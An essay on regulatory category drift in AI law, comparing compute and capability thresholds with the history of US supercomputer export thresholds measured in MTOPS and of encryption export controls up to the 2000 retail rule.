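# How legal categories for AI change as the technology becomes ordinary

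## What a regulatory category is and how one can change

A regulatory category is a class of things or uses that a rule defines in order to attach duties to them. Most law on artificial intelligence works through such categories. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring staff or scoring credit. An executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models", large general models that could pose serious security risks. US export controls restrict sales to China of chips above a set performance level. A company must determine whether its product falls into one of these categories before it can know its duties.

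Category drift is change over time in what a category covers or what it does in practice. It can happen when legislators add exemptions or a new president revokes the last one's orders, but also when the wording stays the same and the technology changes, for example as chips get faster.

### Three ways to draw the line

Lawmakers sort technologies into categories so that they can impose duties on some people and exempt others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics wrote at the state governor's request, argues that these duties should be proportionate to risk and that firms should have the means to comply. Some older laws sort businesses using a threshold, a number that determines whether something falls inside a category. US businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from the record-keeping duties of federal labour law, while banks with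 $250 billion or more in assets get closer supervision from the Federal Reserve.

A regulatory category can be defined by what a technology is used for. The AI Act's high-risk list works this way, and *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) recommends it as the normal method, because a rule about hiring software applies whatever technique the software uses. This method works poorly for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The same model can screen tenants, draft a contract and write a children's story, and the company that trained it may not know about any of these uses.

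Regulators can instead draw the line at a measured level of technical performance. For chips, the US has used total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For models, lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training. Biden's order set the threshold at 10^26 and the AI Act at 10^25. Training compute fits this group only loosely, since it measures the work that goes into a model, not what the model can do. Its advantage is that developers estimate it for their own budgets before training starts, so they learn early that duties will apply.

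The remaining way is to test what models can do and include those that reach a given level. The US adopted this approach in June 2026 for "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities count as advanced under a classified test. Testing is the most direct way to measure what worries governments. The governance scholar Matthijs Maas, whose work *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) reviews, also prefers targeting capabilities rather than techniques, which often have both civilian and military uses or match no identifiable harm. But no one can test a model until it exists, and people have to agree on the test. Wang and colleagues add that the tasks in standard benchmarks are often unlike the work people give to models.

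*The California Report* compares quantities that could define a regulatory category by when each becomes known, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. The lack of outside checks has already caused trouble in New York, where AI rules left companies to decide whether they were covered. The result was widespread "null compliance", in which companies published nothing and outsiders could not tell which were exempt and which were breaking the rules.

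### The vehicle in the park

A proxy is something easy to measure that a rule uses in place of the risk it is meant to reduce. A well-known legal example is a sign reading "no vehicles in the park", which the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) uses in *Recurring Dilemmas* to show how a rule can fail to match its purpose. If the council wants quiet, the ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out silent vehicles, and under-inclusive because it allows noisy protest marches. The council could ban disturbing noise directly, but then every warden would have to judge how loud is too loud. So the council accepts some mismatches in return for a rule that anyone can apply.

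New technology can make a rule, such as a council's ban on vehicles in a park, fit its purpose less well. Bennett Moses imagines "bubble cars" that make no noise and bounce harmlessly off whatever they hit, and noisy "hover cars" that fly above the park and so never enter it. The ban would stop the harmless bubble cars and allow the noisy hover cars. On her account, nobody chose this misfit, because the council weighed clarity against accuracy only for the vehicles it knew, and later inventions upset that balance.

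AI thresholds can also cover too much or too little. Wang and colleagues note that a compute threshold can cover a climate model and miss a bot that takes little computing power to build but spreads misinformation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the computation used in pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a mass of text, as a good example of a proxy that goes wrong. Capability tests reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes setting thresholds by expected harm, comparing the harm in a given scenario with and without AI help. This still requires benchmark scores as proxies for what a model can do, and the result also depends on how the developer releases the model.

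Companies also respond to proxies. They learn to "optimise for regulatory categories rather than substantive outcomes", in the words of *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025). Wang and colleagues give the example of EU law on genetically modified crops, which singled out those made by recombinant DNA, and seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The new crops had similar commercial traits and possibly equal or greater risks.

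### Six kinds of change

Categories change in at least six ways, which often overlap.

1. **The number is revised.** Lawmakers keep the category and its measure and move the threshold. Congress held the limit on an individual's gift to an election candidate at $1,000 from 1976 to 2002 and then tied it to inflation, a case that *Litigating Policy Drift* (2023) recounts in a study of rigid rules in US courts. Washington revised its export limits on supercomputers repeatedly.
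2. **The technology overtakes an unchanged number.** The text stands still. The same study describes the $200 federal tax of 1934 on machine guns and similar weapons. In today's money that was more than $4,000, enough to put most buyers off. In 2023 the tax was still $200, about a twentieth of its original worth. Inflation did to this tax what faster hardware does to a performance threshold.
3. **Exceptions multiply.** The line stays put while more and more goes around it, because officials add exemptions or because people crowd into an old one. The political scientist Jacob Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, describes crowding. A little-noticed clause in a US law of 1974 freed health plans that employers finance directly from state regulation. Employers rushed to set up such plans, and the states lost much of their grip on health insurance.
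4. **Application is postponed.** The category is on the statute book, but its duties begin later than the law first promised. The EU has done this with its high-risk rules.
5. **The measure is replaced.** The aim survives and the yardstick changes. A California law of 1872, in Bennett Moses's telling, presumed that a husband living with his wife was the father of her child unless he was impotent. Blood tests made that a crude way of finding out, and in 1980 the state changed the rule to admit them.
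6. **The category is withdrawn.** The rule that created it goes. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the duties on dual-use foundation models went with it.

A legal category can change while the law's text stays the same, as when circumstances overtake a number in the law or many people start using an old exemption. Such changes are easy to miss, and they can also happen in categories without numbers. *Litigating Policy Drift* distinguishes "interval freezing", where a figure stays fixed, from "categorical freezing", where a boundary does. US laws that take the vote from people with felony convictions are an example of the second. The number of people who had lost the vote rose from 1.17 million in 1976 to 6.1 million by 2016, chiefly because the country imprisoned far more people. According to the study, drift is easier to anticipate when a figure is frozen,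 because inflation and population growth are the usual causes. Whether computing grows as regularly matters a good deal for AI thresholds.

### What "ordinary" means

People often say that a category decays because its technology has become ordinary. "Ordinary" is a useful term only if it refers to things one can measure, and four are enough: the price of a given level of performance, the number of independent suppliers, whether buyers can get the technology from foreign sellers outside the rule-maker's reach, and how many people or firms use it day to day.

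A technology's price and its number of suppliers affect different reasons for having a rule. A change in price can undo a rule by itself. Some American states protected cattle drovers by allowing farmers to claim for trampled crops only if they had put up a proper fence. Bennett Moses recounts that barbed wire then made it cheap to fence large tracts, and statutes meant to keep the range open no longer had that effect. The fewer suppliers a market has, the more easily a regulator can police it. Wang and colleagues observe that a handful of companies supply the large models on which others build, which leaves regulators few firms to watch. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, removes both that advantage and the national border as a point of control.

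Everyday use is at least as often a reason to keep or tighten regulation as to relax it. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra scrutiny on online platforms once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. California still limits the height of each stair step to 7.5 inches, though stairs are as ordinary as any technology. A category meant to keep something scarce, such as an export control on fast chips, loses its purpose as that thing spreads. But if the category exists because a use can hurt people, it may matter more when everyone adopts that use. Most gradual changes in AI law look different depending on which of these purposes the rule had.

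### Why rules and technology come apart

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known account of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen"; by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. Writers on AI frequently cite this control dilemma, often as if it were inescapable. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable and wanted governance that adapts as evidence comes in. In an expert survey on European AI policy, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), most respondents expected AI to outrun governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade and thought this highly undesirable. One respondent objected that the claim that law lags behind technology is old and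 does not always hold.

Regulatory disconnection occurs when a rule no longer fits the technology it was written for. In *Regulatory connection II*, Brownsword and Goodwin (2012) start from an ideal, which is for regulation to "bind to the technology and to evolve with it". Legislators can approach this ideal by writing in general terms, by letting ministers fill in the details, or by trusting courts to read a rule in the light of its purpose. Each method makes the law more flexible but less predictable, and businesses need to know what the law requires of them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) suggests a compromise for AI in which the statute sets an outer boundary that a non-specialist can apply, and secondary rules define the finer tiers so that officials can update them without amending the statute.

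Bennett Moses doubts that careful drafting alone can keep a law from becoming outdated. A law requiring anti-lock brakes on every car favours one device, so a careful legislator would set a required stopping distance instead. A future car with poor brakes could fail that test while protecting people just as well in some other way. The legislator could go broader and forbid harmful collisions, but an inventive engineer could defeat that rule too. A general duty to preserve human life would never become outdated, but it would give car makers no guidance. Every usable rule is more specific than that and relies on assumptions about the machines of its day. She proposes relying on agencies, courts and law reform bodies to keep adjusting the law.

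The AI Act tries to keep its notion of "systemic risk" from becoming outdated by tying it partly to the most advanced models of the moment. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that it could still become outdated, because newer models may overtake these before enforcement can adapt.

Political scientists came to this subject by studying the welfare state. In *Institutional change in advanced political economies*, the introduction to a 2005 volume, Streeck and Thelen complained that their colleagues understated how far institutions had changed, often by treating every shift as a minor adjustment. The year before, Hacker had defined policy drift as a change in what policies do "without significant changes in those policies' structure". In his scheme, how a policy changes depends on how hard the political system makes it to pass new law and how hard it is to turn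 the existing policy to new ends from within. If both are hard, the policy drifts. If only passing new law is hard, officials or firms convert the old policy to other purposes. If only conversion is hard, politicians layer a new policy on top of the old one. If neither is hard, they rewrite or abolish the old policy.

Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, use "drift" only for cases where the formal rules stay fixed. Category drift, as defined above, also includes revisions and repeals. Hacker's scheme still gives a rough expectation for AI. An executive order can be withdrawn with one signature, whereas a statutory threshold that several institutions must agree to amend is more likely to stay unchanged while the technology passes it.

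### Failure, retirement and politics

A drifting rule may be doing no harm. The "mailbox rule" of contract law, which deals with acceptances sent by post, has little left to do now that people write to each other instantly, and nobody is worse off. Drift did do harm in the case of the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Congress meant the Act to earn copyright owners something from digital copying, but built it around digital tape. When copying moved to the Internet, the Act stayed in force and the owners went largely uncompensated. Bennett Moses sees no real reason to repeal it, but thinks that achieving its original goal would now take another law. So a regulator who sees a category empty or fill up has to find out whether the danger has gone or only moved somewhere else, which falling prices and rising sales do not settle.

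*Litigating Policy Drift* argues that there is also no neutral standard for when to update a rule. One side calls an unchanged rule firm and the other calls it outdated, and both descriptions may be accurate. Hacker argued that much of the drift in American social policy was deliberate. When reformers tried in the early 1990s to extend health cover as private insurance shrank, their opponents only had to block them for protection to decline under an unchanged law. Galvin and Hacker write that drift can also result from neglect, and that legislators try hard to guard against it by including automatic updates, such as a link to inflation. Precise rules are a more doubtful defence. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026), drawing on older legal scholarship, notes that they leave officials less room to let a policy weaken, but also help anyone who can predict how the authorities will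 judge compliance.

A category can also change for purely political reasons. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, while the models it covered were growing more capable.

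## Supercomputers: an export threshold raised again and again, 1990s to 2006

The closest precedent for the performance thresholds that the US has set for AI chips since October 2022 is an older control on fast computers. In the 1990s and early 2000s, American firms needed a government licence to sell computers above a set speed to countries such as China and Russia, where weapons designers might use them to simulate nuclear explosions or develop aircraft and submarines. Presidents revised these controls seven times between 1993 and January 2002. By then the threshold was nearly a thousand times higher than at the start, according to *Export Controls* (2002), one of several critical reviews by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress.

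### Why exporters wanted a number

The first controls had no fixed threshold. The US firm Cray Research introduced supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and once Japan could also build them, the two countries agreed in 1984 to coordinate exports through informal guidelines. This worked until the mid- to late 1980s. Johnston (1998) explains in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that the machines were large and few and needed long-term support from the manufacturer, so hardly anyone could buy and run one in secret.

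Then smaller machines began to reach similar speeds, and American manufacturers complained of losing markets to Japanese and European rivals. They lobbied for a precise definition of a supercomputer, hoping to limit the Defense Department's power to disrupt their sales. Congress wrote one into a trade act in 1988. In 1991 the Commerce Department, which issues the licences, began to rate computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and a revised agreement with Japan applied safeguards to every machine above 195 MTOPS. By 1993 some workstations, powerful desktop machines for engineers, had passed that speed.

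### What MTOPS measured

MTOPS measured a computer's composite theoretical performance. To calculate it, an engineer took the maximum rate at which each arithmetic unit could complete operations and adjusted it for the length of the numbers, so that a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds of a 64-bit one. The engineer then added up the adjusted rates, counting the first in full and the others at a discount.

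Manufacturers estimated the performance of Intel's 550-megahertz Pentium III Xeon, a 1999 server chip, at 1,283 MTOPS for one processor, 2,383 for two, 4,584 for four and 8,983 for eight, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). Each extra processor added about 1,100 MTOPS.

An engineer could calculate a computer's MTOPS rating from its design alone, but the result was its peak performance. A working computer spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other processors, and the formula largely ignored these delays. In December 1997 a group of officials, academics and industry representatives found that the performance of delivered machines could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. They advised the government to re-examine any such measure every two years. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the rating depended heavily, perhaps entirely, on a chip's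 clock rate. By 2000, experts in government and industry agreed that MTOPS was no longer valid.

The rating was an even poorer guide to military usefulness. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) note in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress, that engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS. The Energy Department concluded in 1998 that a new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on personal computers. It expected faster machines to help China's programme most, especially if a treaty ended all nuclear testing. On this account, a computer's danger depended largely on whether its owner had good data from earlier tests, which no speed rating could measure.

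### The thresholds, 1992 to 2002

In September 1993 the Clinton administration raised the threshold for defining a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested and raised its own threshold only to 1,500, which also became the general US licensing level in 1994.

The administration redesigned the system in January 1996, sorting countries into four tiers by the risk they posed to US security. Exporters needed no licence for tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan. For tier 2, which included most of Latin America and much of Asia, they needed one for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. For tier 3, a group of 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel, the threshold was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, faced a virtual embargo.

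People usually use "the threshold" to mean the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3. The first two rows below show the definition of a supercomputer before the tiers existed.

| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | Multiple of the previous figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 | |
| September 1993 | 2,000 | 10.3 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 3.5 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
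| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The separate limit for military buyers disappeared in August 2000, and tier 2 merged into tier 1 the following January.

The threshold rose from 2,000 in September 1993 to 190,000 in January 2002. That is a factor of 95 in 100 months, or one doubling roughly every 15 months. The average pace is the same measured from January 1996, when the threshold was 7,000. But the rise was uneven, since the threshold stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years and then rose about 27-fold in two and a half.

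Ordinary processors improved at a similar rate. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) put a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip at about 408 MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktops of 2004 between 6,000 and 12,000. That is a 15- to 29-fold increase in six years, or a doubling every 15 to 19 months. Over the whole period, the threshold rose as fast as the performance of home computers, or slightly faster.

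Officials set the July 1999 threshold of 12,300 MTOPS to match a server with eight Pentium III processors that they expected on the market in mid-2000, and the January 2002 threshold of 190,000 to match one with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. The threshold rose roughly fifteenfold, and faster chips account for a factor of a little under four, since a single processor in the first server rated 1,750 MTOPS and a single Itanium about 6,500. The other factor of four came from the number of processors and reflects a decision to treat a much bigger server as ordinary.

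### What pushed the number up

Consumer chips put the most visible pressure on the threshold. In October 1999 AMD's Athlon was rated at 2,130 MTOPS and Motorola's G4 at 2,469, so either desktop chip alone exceeded the limit for military buyers in tier 3. Motorola expected to have a G4 rated at 4,630 MTOPS by the following July. If the 1996 limits had stayed in place, a licensing system for supercomputers would soon have covered a large share of all new computers.

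Clustering was a bigger problem for the logic of the control. Engineers had learned to network many ordinary computers to work on one problem, and no single computer in the cluster needed a licence. By May 1999 clusters of off-the-shelf parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the threshold the administration announced more than a year later was 28,000. One such cluster was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. In February 2000 analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that clusters performed up to a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers and that linking the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. They wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

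Clusters still had limits. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that running one was harder than building one, because staff had to do by hand much of the scheduling that a manufacturer's software would otherwise handle. Some problems cannot be divided into pieces for machines to solve side by side, and some battlefield uses need answers faster than a cluster can provide them. Offices within the Defense Department disagreed about how much these limits mattered. Two said that clusters had made all controls on fast computers ineffective, while the department's intelligence agency and its agency overseeing technology exports thought that countries of concern still faced serious obstacles.

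A classified government study warned in 1994 that advances in computing would seriously weaken the controls by the turn of the century. In 1995, a Stanford University team commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments gave a similar warning about clustering.

Manufacturers also argued that controls merely sent customers to foreign suppliers. GAO looked for such suppliers in 1998 and found few. A companion report of the same month, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), identified three Japanese firms as the only global competitors of American ones. Japan and Germany also had their own export controls. No US exporter could name a sale it had lost to a foreign competitor in a tier 3 country.

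The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a "Cold War concept" and that what mattered was whether a product, American-made or not, was too common anywhere in the world to track. The Stanford team had similarly argued that a computer became uncontrollable once firms had sold it openly for two years.

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency pointed out an awkward consequence of this argument when it reviewed GAO's draft. Americans dominated the market, so their exports helped create the availability that then justified exporting more. The argument has some force for cheap chips that sell in the millions, but much less for large servers. The Defense Department wrote in 1999 that manufacturers would make four- and eight-processor systems in the millions. The industry study it relied on forecast about 550,000 four-processor machines in 2000 and fewer than 200,000 with eight,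 most of them going to the US and its allies.

### Fewer licences and a new law

After the rules were relaxed in 1996, far fewer computers needed an export licence. Commerce approved 395 licences for fast computers in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997. GAO cautioned that the rule change might not explain the whole drop. Weak demand does not explain it, because exports of machines above 2,000 MTOPS rose from 815 in fiscal 1996 to 3,330 in fiscal 1997. Almost 96 percent of the computers that firms exported over those two years needed no licence.

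Sellers had taken over much of the screening of buyers from the government and had to judge for themselves whether a customer in China or Russia was civilian or military, and some got it wrong. Seventeen computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Investigators traced another machine, made by Sun Microsystems, to a Chinese military research institute.

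Johnston writes that these discoveries gave advocates of tighter controls in Congress their chance. In November 1997 they used the defence authorization act for fiscal 1998 to require exporters to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Officials at Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then had ten days to object, and a single objection meant the sale needed a licence. The act also required the government to inspect each machine after delivery.

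The act also required the president to justify any change to the threshold in a report to Congress. The report had to cover the extent to which other countries could supply computers between the old level and the new one, every militarily significant use of such computers, and the effect of those uses on US security. A higher notification level could not take effect until six months after the report.

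Despite the new duties, Clinton and his successor, George W. Bush, raised the threshold five more times, from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The six-month wait applied only to notification, so a president could change the licensing level at once. In August 2000, for example, Clinton raised the licensing level to 28,000 immediately, but exporters had to keep giving notice of sales above 12,500 until the following February.

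Notification let officials look at far more sales than licensing alone would have. Between November 1997 and August 1999 they cleared 4,092 computers for tier 3 countries, nearly half of them for China, and GAO estimated that 141 might be going to sensitive users. Inspections achieved less, since inspectors could confirm a computer's location but not how it was used. By January 2002 about 700 checks in China were still outstanding, partly because the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit.

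Because the act expressed its requirements in MTOPS, a president could raise the number but could not easily stop using the unit, an effect its sponsors probably did not intend. In December 2001 the European Union proposed that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, abandon MTOPS for computers. US officials refused, partly on the ground that American law required it. Clinton had recommended as he left office that Congress repeal the provisions, but the House of Representatives rejected repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

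### The argument over justification

In 1998, before the new reports began, GAO found the first relaxation poorly supported. It wrote that the Stanford study behind the 1996 tiers offered no empirical evidence that exports of computers up to 7,000 MTOPS could not be controlled, and that the administration had never analysed the threat from selling them to countries of concern.

GAO also criticized the reports to Congress. In 1999 it objected that the president's case relied on computers being "widely available" and "uncontrollable", terms that no law or regulation defined. It asked Commerce to define them, and Commerce answered that they required judgement. The following year GAO found that the administration had discussed only 22 of the 172 military applications that a government-sponsored study had identified on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Officials had used only 3 of the study's 10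 categories.

The 2002 review was the most damaging. The administration had told Congress that servers of about 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available early that year and listed ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys did. The request to raise the threshold had come from a coalition of computer firms co-chaired by Unisys's director of government affairs. Commerce replied that a majority of Wassenaar members had also been pressing for decontrol. Commerce had not formally studied foreign supply, and its officials explained that industry had made its case informally.

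The Defense and Commerce Departments argued in 1999 that the US military depended on a healthy domestic computer industry, so the greater danger to security was losing sales and the research they paid for. GAO agreed that the industry mattered but pointed out that only about 6 percent of fast-computer exports went to tier 3 countries. Licensing figures from 2001 support GAO's point. Exporters filed just 16 applications for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and Commerce approved 15. The rule affected so few sales and blocked so few of them that it was a small burden on the industry, though it may not have protected security much either.

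The State Department conceded some of the gaps in the president's report but held that fast computers were beyond control. According to the Defense Department, computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of its own computing needs. GAO took this as a reason for caution, since the new threshold would release from control nearly all the computing that a modern military used. State concluded instead that a control set at any enforceable level would leave most military work untouched. Its officials added that nuclear design did not need the fastest machines and could be done on uncontrolled ones, though somewhat more slowly.

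GAO was right about the law, because the reports left out analysis that Congress had required. On the substance, State had the better argument about the long run, since clusters were improving every year. But the case for raising the threshold in January 2002 was poor. Few machines of that speed were on sale, and a 2001 Energy Department study had found that effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would already help Chinese weapons designers. Waiting a year would have cost exporters little and kept ready-made servers from buyers who would then have had to use less convenient clusters. Defense officials told GAO that the threshold was based on the market and on what the administration believed it could control, not on military applications.

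The 2002 increase also bypassed the other Wassenaar members, whose agreed level was still 28,000 MTOPS. The US kept that level on its control list but widened a licence exception, which lets exporters ship a controlled item without an individual licence. Commerce defended this as consistent with the agreement. GAO replied that the effective threshold was 190,000 MTOPS, because exporters needed no licence below it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2003), the Commerce agency in charge of export controls, announced that the control list's threshold rose to the same level in December 2003.

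### A different measure

By 2000, everyone involved had accepted that MTOPS needed replacing, and GAO collected the proposals. Counting processors would have spared officials from revising the rule with each faster chip, but engineers could not agree on what counted as a processor. A standard test program would have measured real performance more closely, but its results changed with the operating system, and some manufacturers warned that designers would find ways around it.

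Two other proposals would have adjusted the threshold automatically. One would have required licences only for computers fast enough to enter the published list of the world's 500 most powerful. The other would have set the limit at a multiple of the performance of whatever chip had recently entered mass production. Either would have ended the repeated announcements. A government official objected that the version based on mass-produced chips had nothing to do with national security, and GAO made the same complaint about presidents' own increases. None of the measures that Commerce's technical advisers examined solved the problem of clusters.

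The Wassenaar countries agreed on a replacement measure in December 2005, and the US adopted it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule dated 24 April 2006. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. The peak rate is then multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, and by 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of these operations per second after weighting. The first threshold was 0.75 weighted teraflops.

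The weighting changed which machines the rule caught. An ordinary microprocessor now counted for a third as much as a vector processor of the same peak speed, so the control fell most heavily on traditional supercomputers from makers such as Cray and NEC. A Pentagon official had suggested something similar in 2000, because those machines could solve some military problems that clusters could not, and experts estimated the market for them at about 300 a year. President Bush told Congress in February 2006 that the formula was easier to calculate than MTOPS and better at distinguishing high-end, special-order machines, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). The formula still measured theoretical peak performance, and GAO again concluded that the president had not fully addressed the three questions in the 1998 act.

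## Encryption, gene splicing and satellites: three other paths, 1976 to 2014

Presidents kept the supercomputer category and raised its threshold, but three other American categories of the same era changed in different ways. The government stopped limiting the strength of encryption sold to private buyers once strong products were widespread. It relaxed its safety rules for gene splicing in stages, as experience and experiments turned up no harm. Congress classed commercial satellites as weapons in 1998, and a January 2013 law let the president reverse most of that.

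### What a key length measures

An encryption program scrambles a message using a mathematical procedure and a key, which is a secret string of binary digits, or bits. The procedure is often public, so an eavesdropper can try every possible key until one works. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys. The table shows how long a computer testing a billion keys a second would take to try every key of each length.

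| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | US export treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | Usually off the munitions list by 1996 |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years | Controls generally relaxed in 1998 |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 585 years | Mass-market products released in January 2000 |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^22 years | Open to private buyers from January 2000 |

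The government worried about how hard it would be to read intercepted messages, and key length was a fair proxy for that, though a badly designed program can leak its secrets however long the key. Building a faster computer is expensive for a manufacturer, but a programmer can lengthen a key with very little effort. In 2000 the Commerce Department let companies lengthen the keys in products it had already reviewed, provided they certified in a letter that nothing else had changed. A fixed limit also becomes harsher over time, because faster computers can run through 40-bit keys sooner, so the products that exporters may sell freely protect their users less.

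### Encryption moves to the Commerce Department

Until the 1970s, cryptography in the US was largely the domain of the National Security Agency (NSA), according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Export law reflected this by putting encryption on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of weapons and military equipment, so most sellers needed the department's licence to export it. A State Department official explained in court papers that the spread of encryption products would help foreign intelligence targets, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their communications.

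By the mid-1990s the State Department generally released products with 40-bit keys to the Commerce Department's looser controls, the National Research Council found. The Council's committee recommended making products that used the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard easy to export as well, and raising the threshold periodically as technology improved, Tech Monitor reported. It also warned that tight controls would encourage foreign competitors to meet demand that American firms could not.

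President Bill Clinton moved export control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department on 15 November 1996. His memorandum, printed in the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996), cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the economic importance of the market. But the accompanying executive order, the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), kept encryption under stricter rules than other civilian goods. Under export law, a product's availability abroad was a ground for loosening controls on it, but Clinton declared that this did not apply to encryption. He judged that exports could do harm even where comparable products were on sale abroad, and that the government could not reveal the facts about foreign availability to the public or the courts without exposing secrets. The Commerce secretary could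 consider foreign products but did not have to.

Officials hoped to trade looser limits for the adoption of key recovery, in which a third party can retrieve a user's key for the authorities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, Commerce first eased controls on products with this feature and on products for financial institutions. In 1998 it relaxed controls on 56-bit products generally, and on stronger products for insurers and the foreign subsidiaries of US companies. That year it also retreated from its demands for key recovery. The Bureau of Industry and Security later deleted the licence exception for key-management systems as obsolete.

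### Code that anyone could read

Encryption software can be a text as well as a product. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. He described it in an academic paper and two C programs, and later wrote instructions in English for programming a computer to carry it out. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish any of this. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed one for all of it. After he sued, it conceded in June 1995 that it did not restrict the paper, but it still required a licence for the code and the instructions.

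A district judge ruled for Bernstein in 1996, and again after Commerce took over the controls. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld her by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the First Amendment protects source code, the human-readable form of a program, because programmers read it to learn one another's ideas. The licensing system was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement of official permission before publishing. The only limit she found on officials' discretion was a reference to national security and foreign policy interests. Commerce had 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president, who faced no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. Clinton's order set out the government's view that it controlled software for what the software did, not for any information it conveyed.

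The Commerce Department's rules regulated encryption code on a floppy disk but not the same code in a printed book, though the department reserved the right to restrict printed pages that a reader could easily scan. Publication weakened the control because a foreigner could buy the book, type in the program and have a copy as good as the original. Inspectors could visit a supercomputer, but they had no way to count or find copies of a program. The government tried to deter publication on the internet, and Philip Zimmermann, whose free e-mail encryption program had many users, gave the court a declaration about the criminal investigation he had faced for it.

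The ruling never became settled precedent. On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The White House had announced a much looser policy two weeks earlier, and the new rules came out before the rehearing. The appeals court sent the case back to the lower court in April 2000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but the litigation ended in 2003.

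### "Retail" replaces key length

The new rule, *Revisions to Encryption Items* (14 January 2000), from the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security), allowed companies to export encryption of any key length to individuals, businesses and other private buyers in nearly every country, usually after a technical review. It also allowed sales of widely sold "retail" products to foreign governments. Anyone could publish source code on the internet without review if the code was free of licence fees and the publisher told the bureau where it was. Posting code where anyone might download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden country.

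Officials decided whether a product was "retail" by looking at its functions, sales volume and distribution, whether buyers could modify it, and how much support it needed from the seller. For most sales, the rules therefore now depended on how common a product was rather than how strong it was. Only months earlier, Commerce had told GAO that "widely available", its standard for computers, was a matter of judgement. For encryption it now published criteria, though without numerical thresholds.

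The category remained, and sales of non-retail products to foreign governments still needed a licence. The embargo on seven states, including Iran and North Korea, also stayed in place. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration dropped the distinction between government and private buyers for the European Union and eight other countries.

The public record does not show how much foreign products contributed to this retreat, because Clinton's order had kept the evidence about them secret. The court ruling and lobbying by American firms also pushed the government toward it. Still, Commerce wrote in the January rule that companies feared the EU would soon let its members export encryption freely to one another, and promised to protect American exporters from any disadvantage. The rule's special treatment of published code and mass-market goods also makes most sense if officials had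 concluded that they could not stop them from spreading.

### Gene splicing: rules ahead of the evidence

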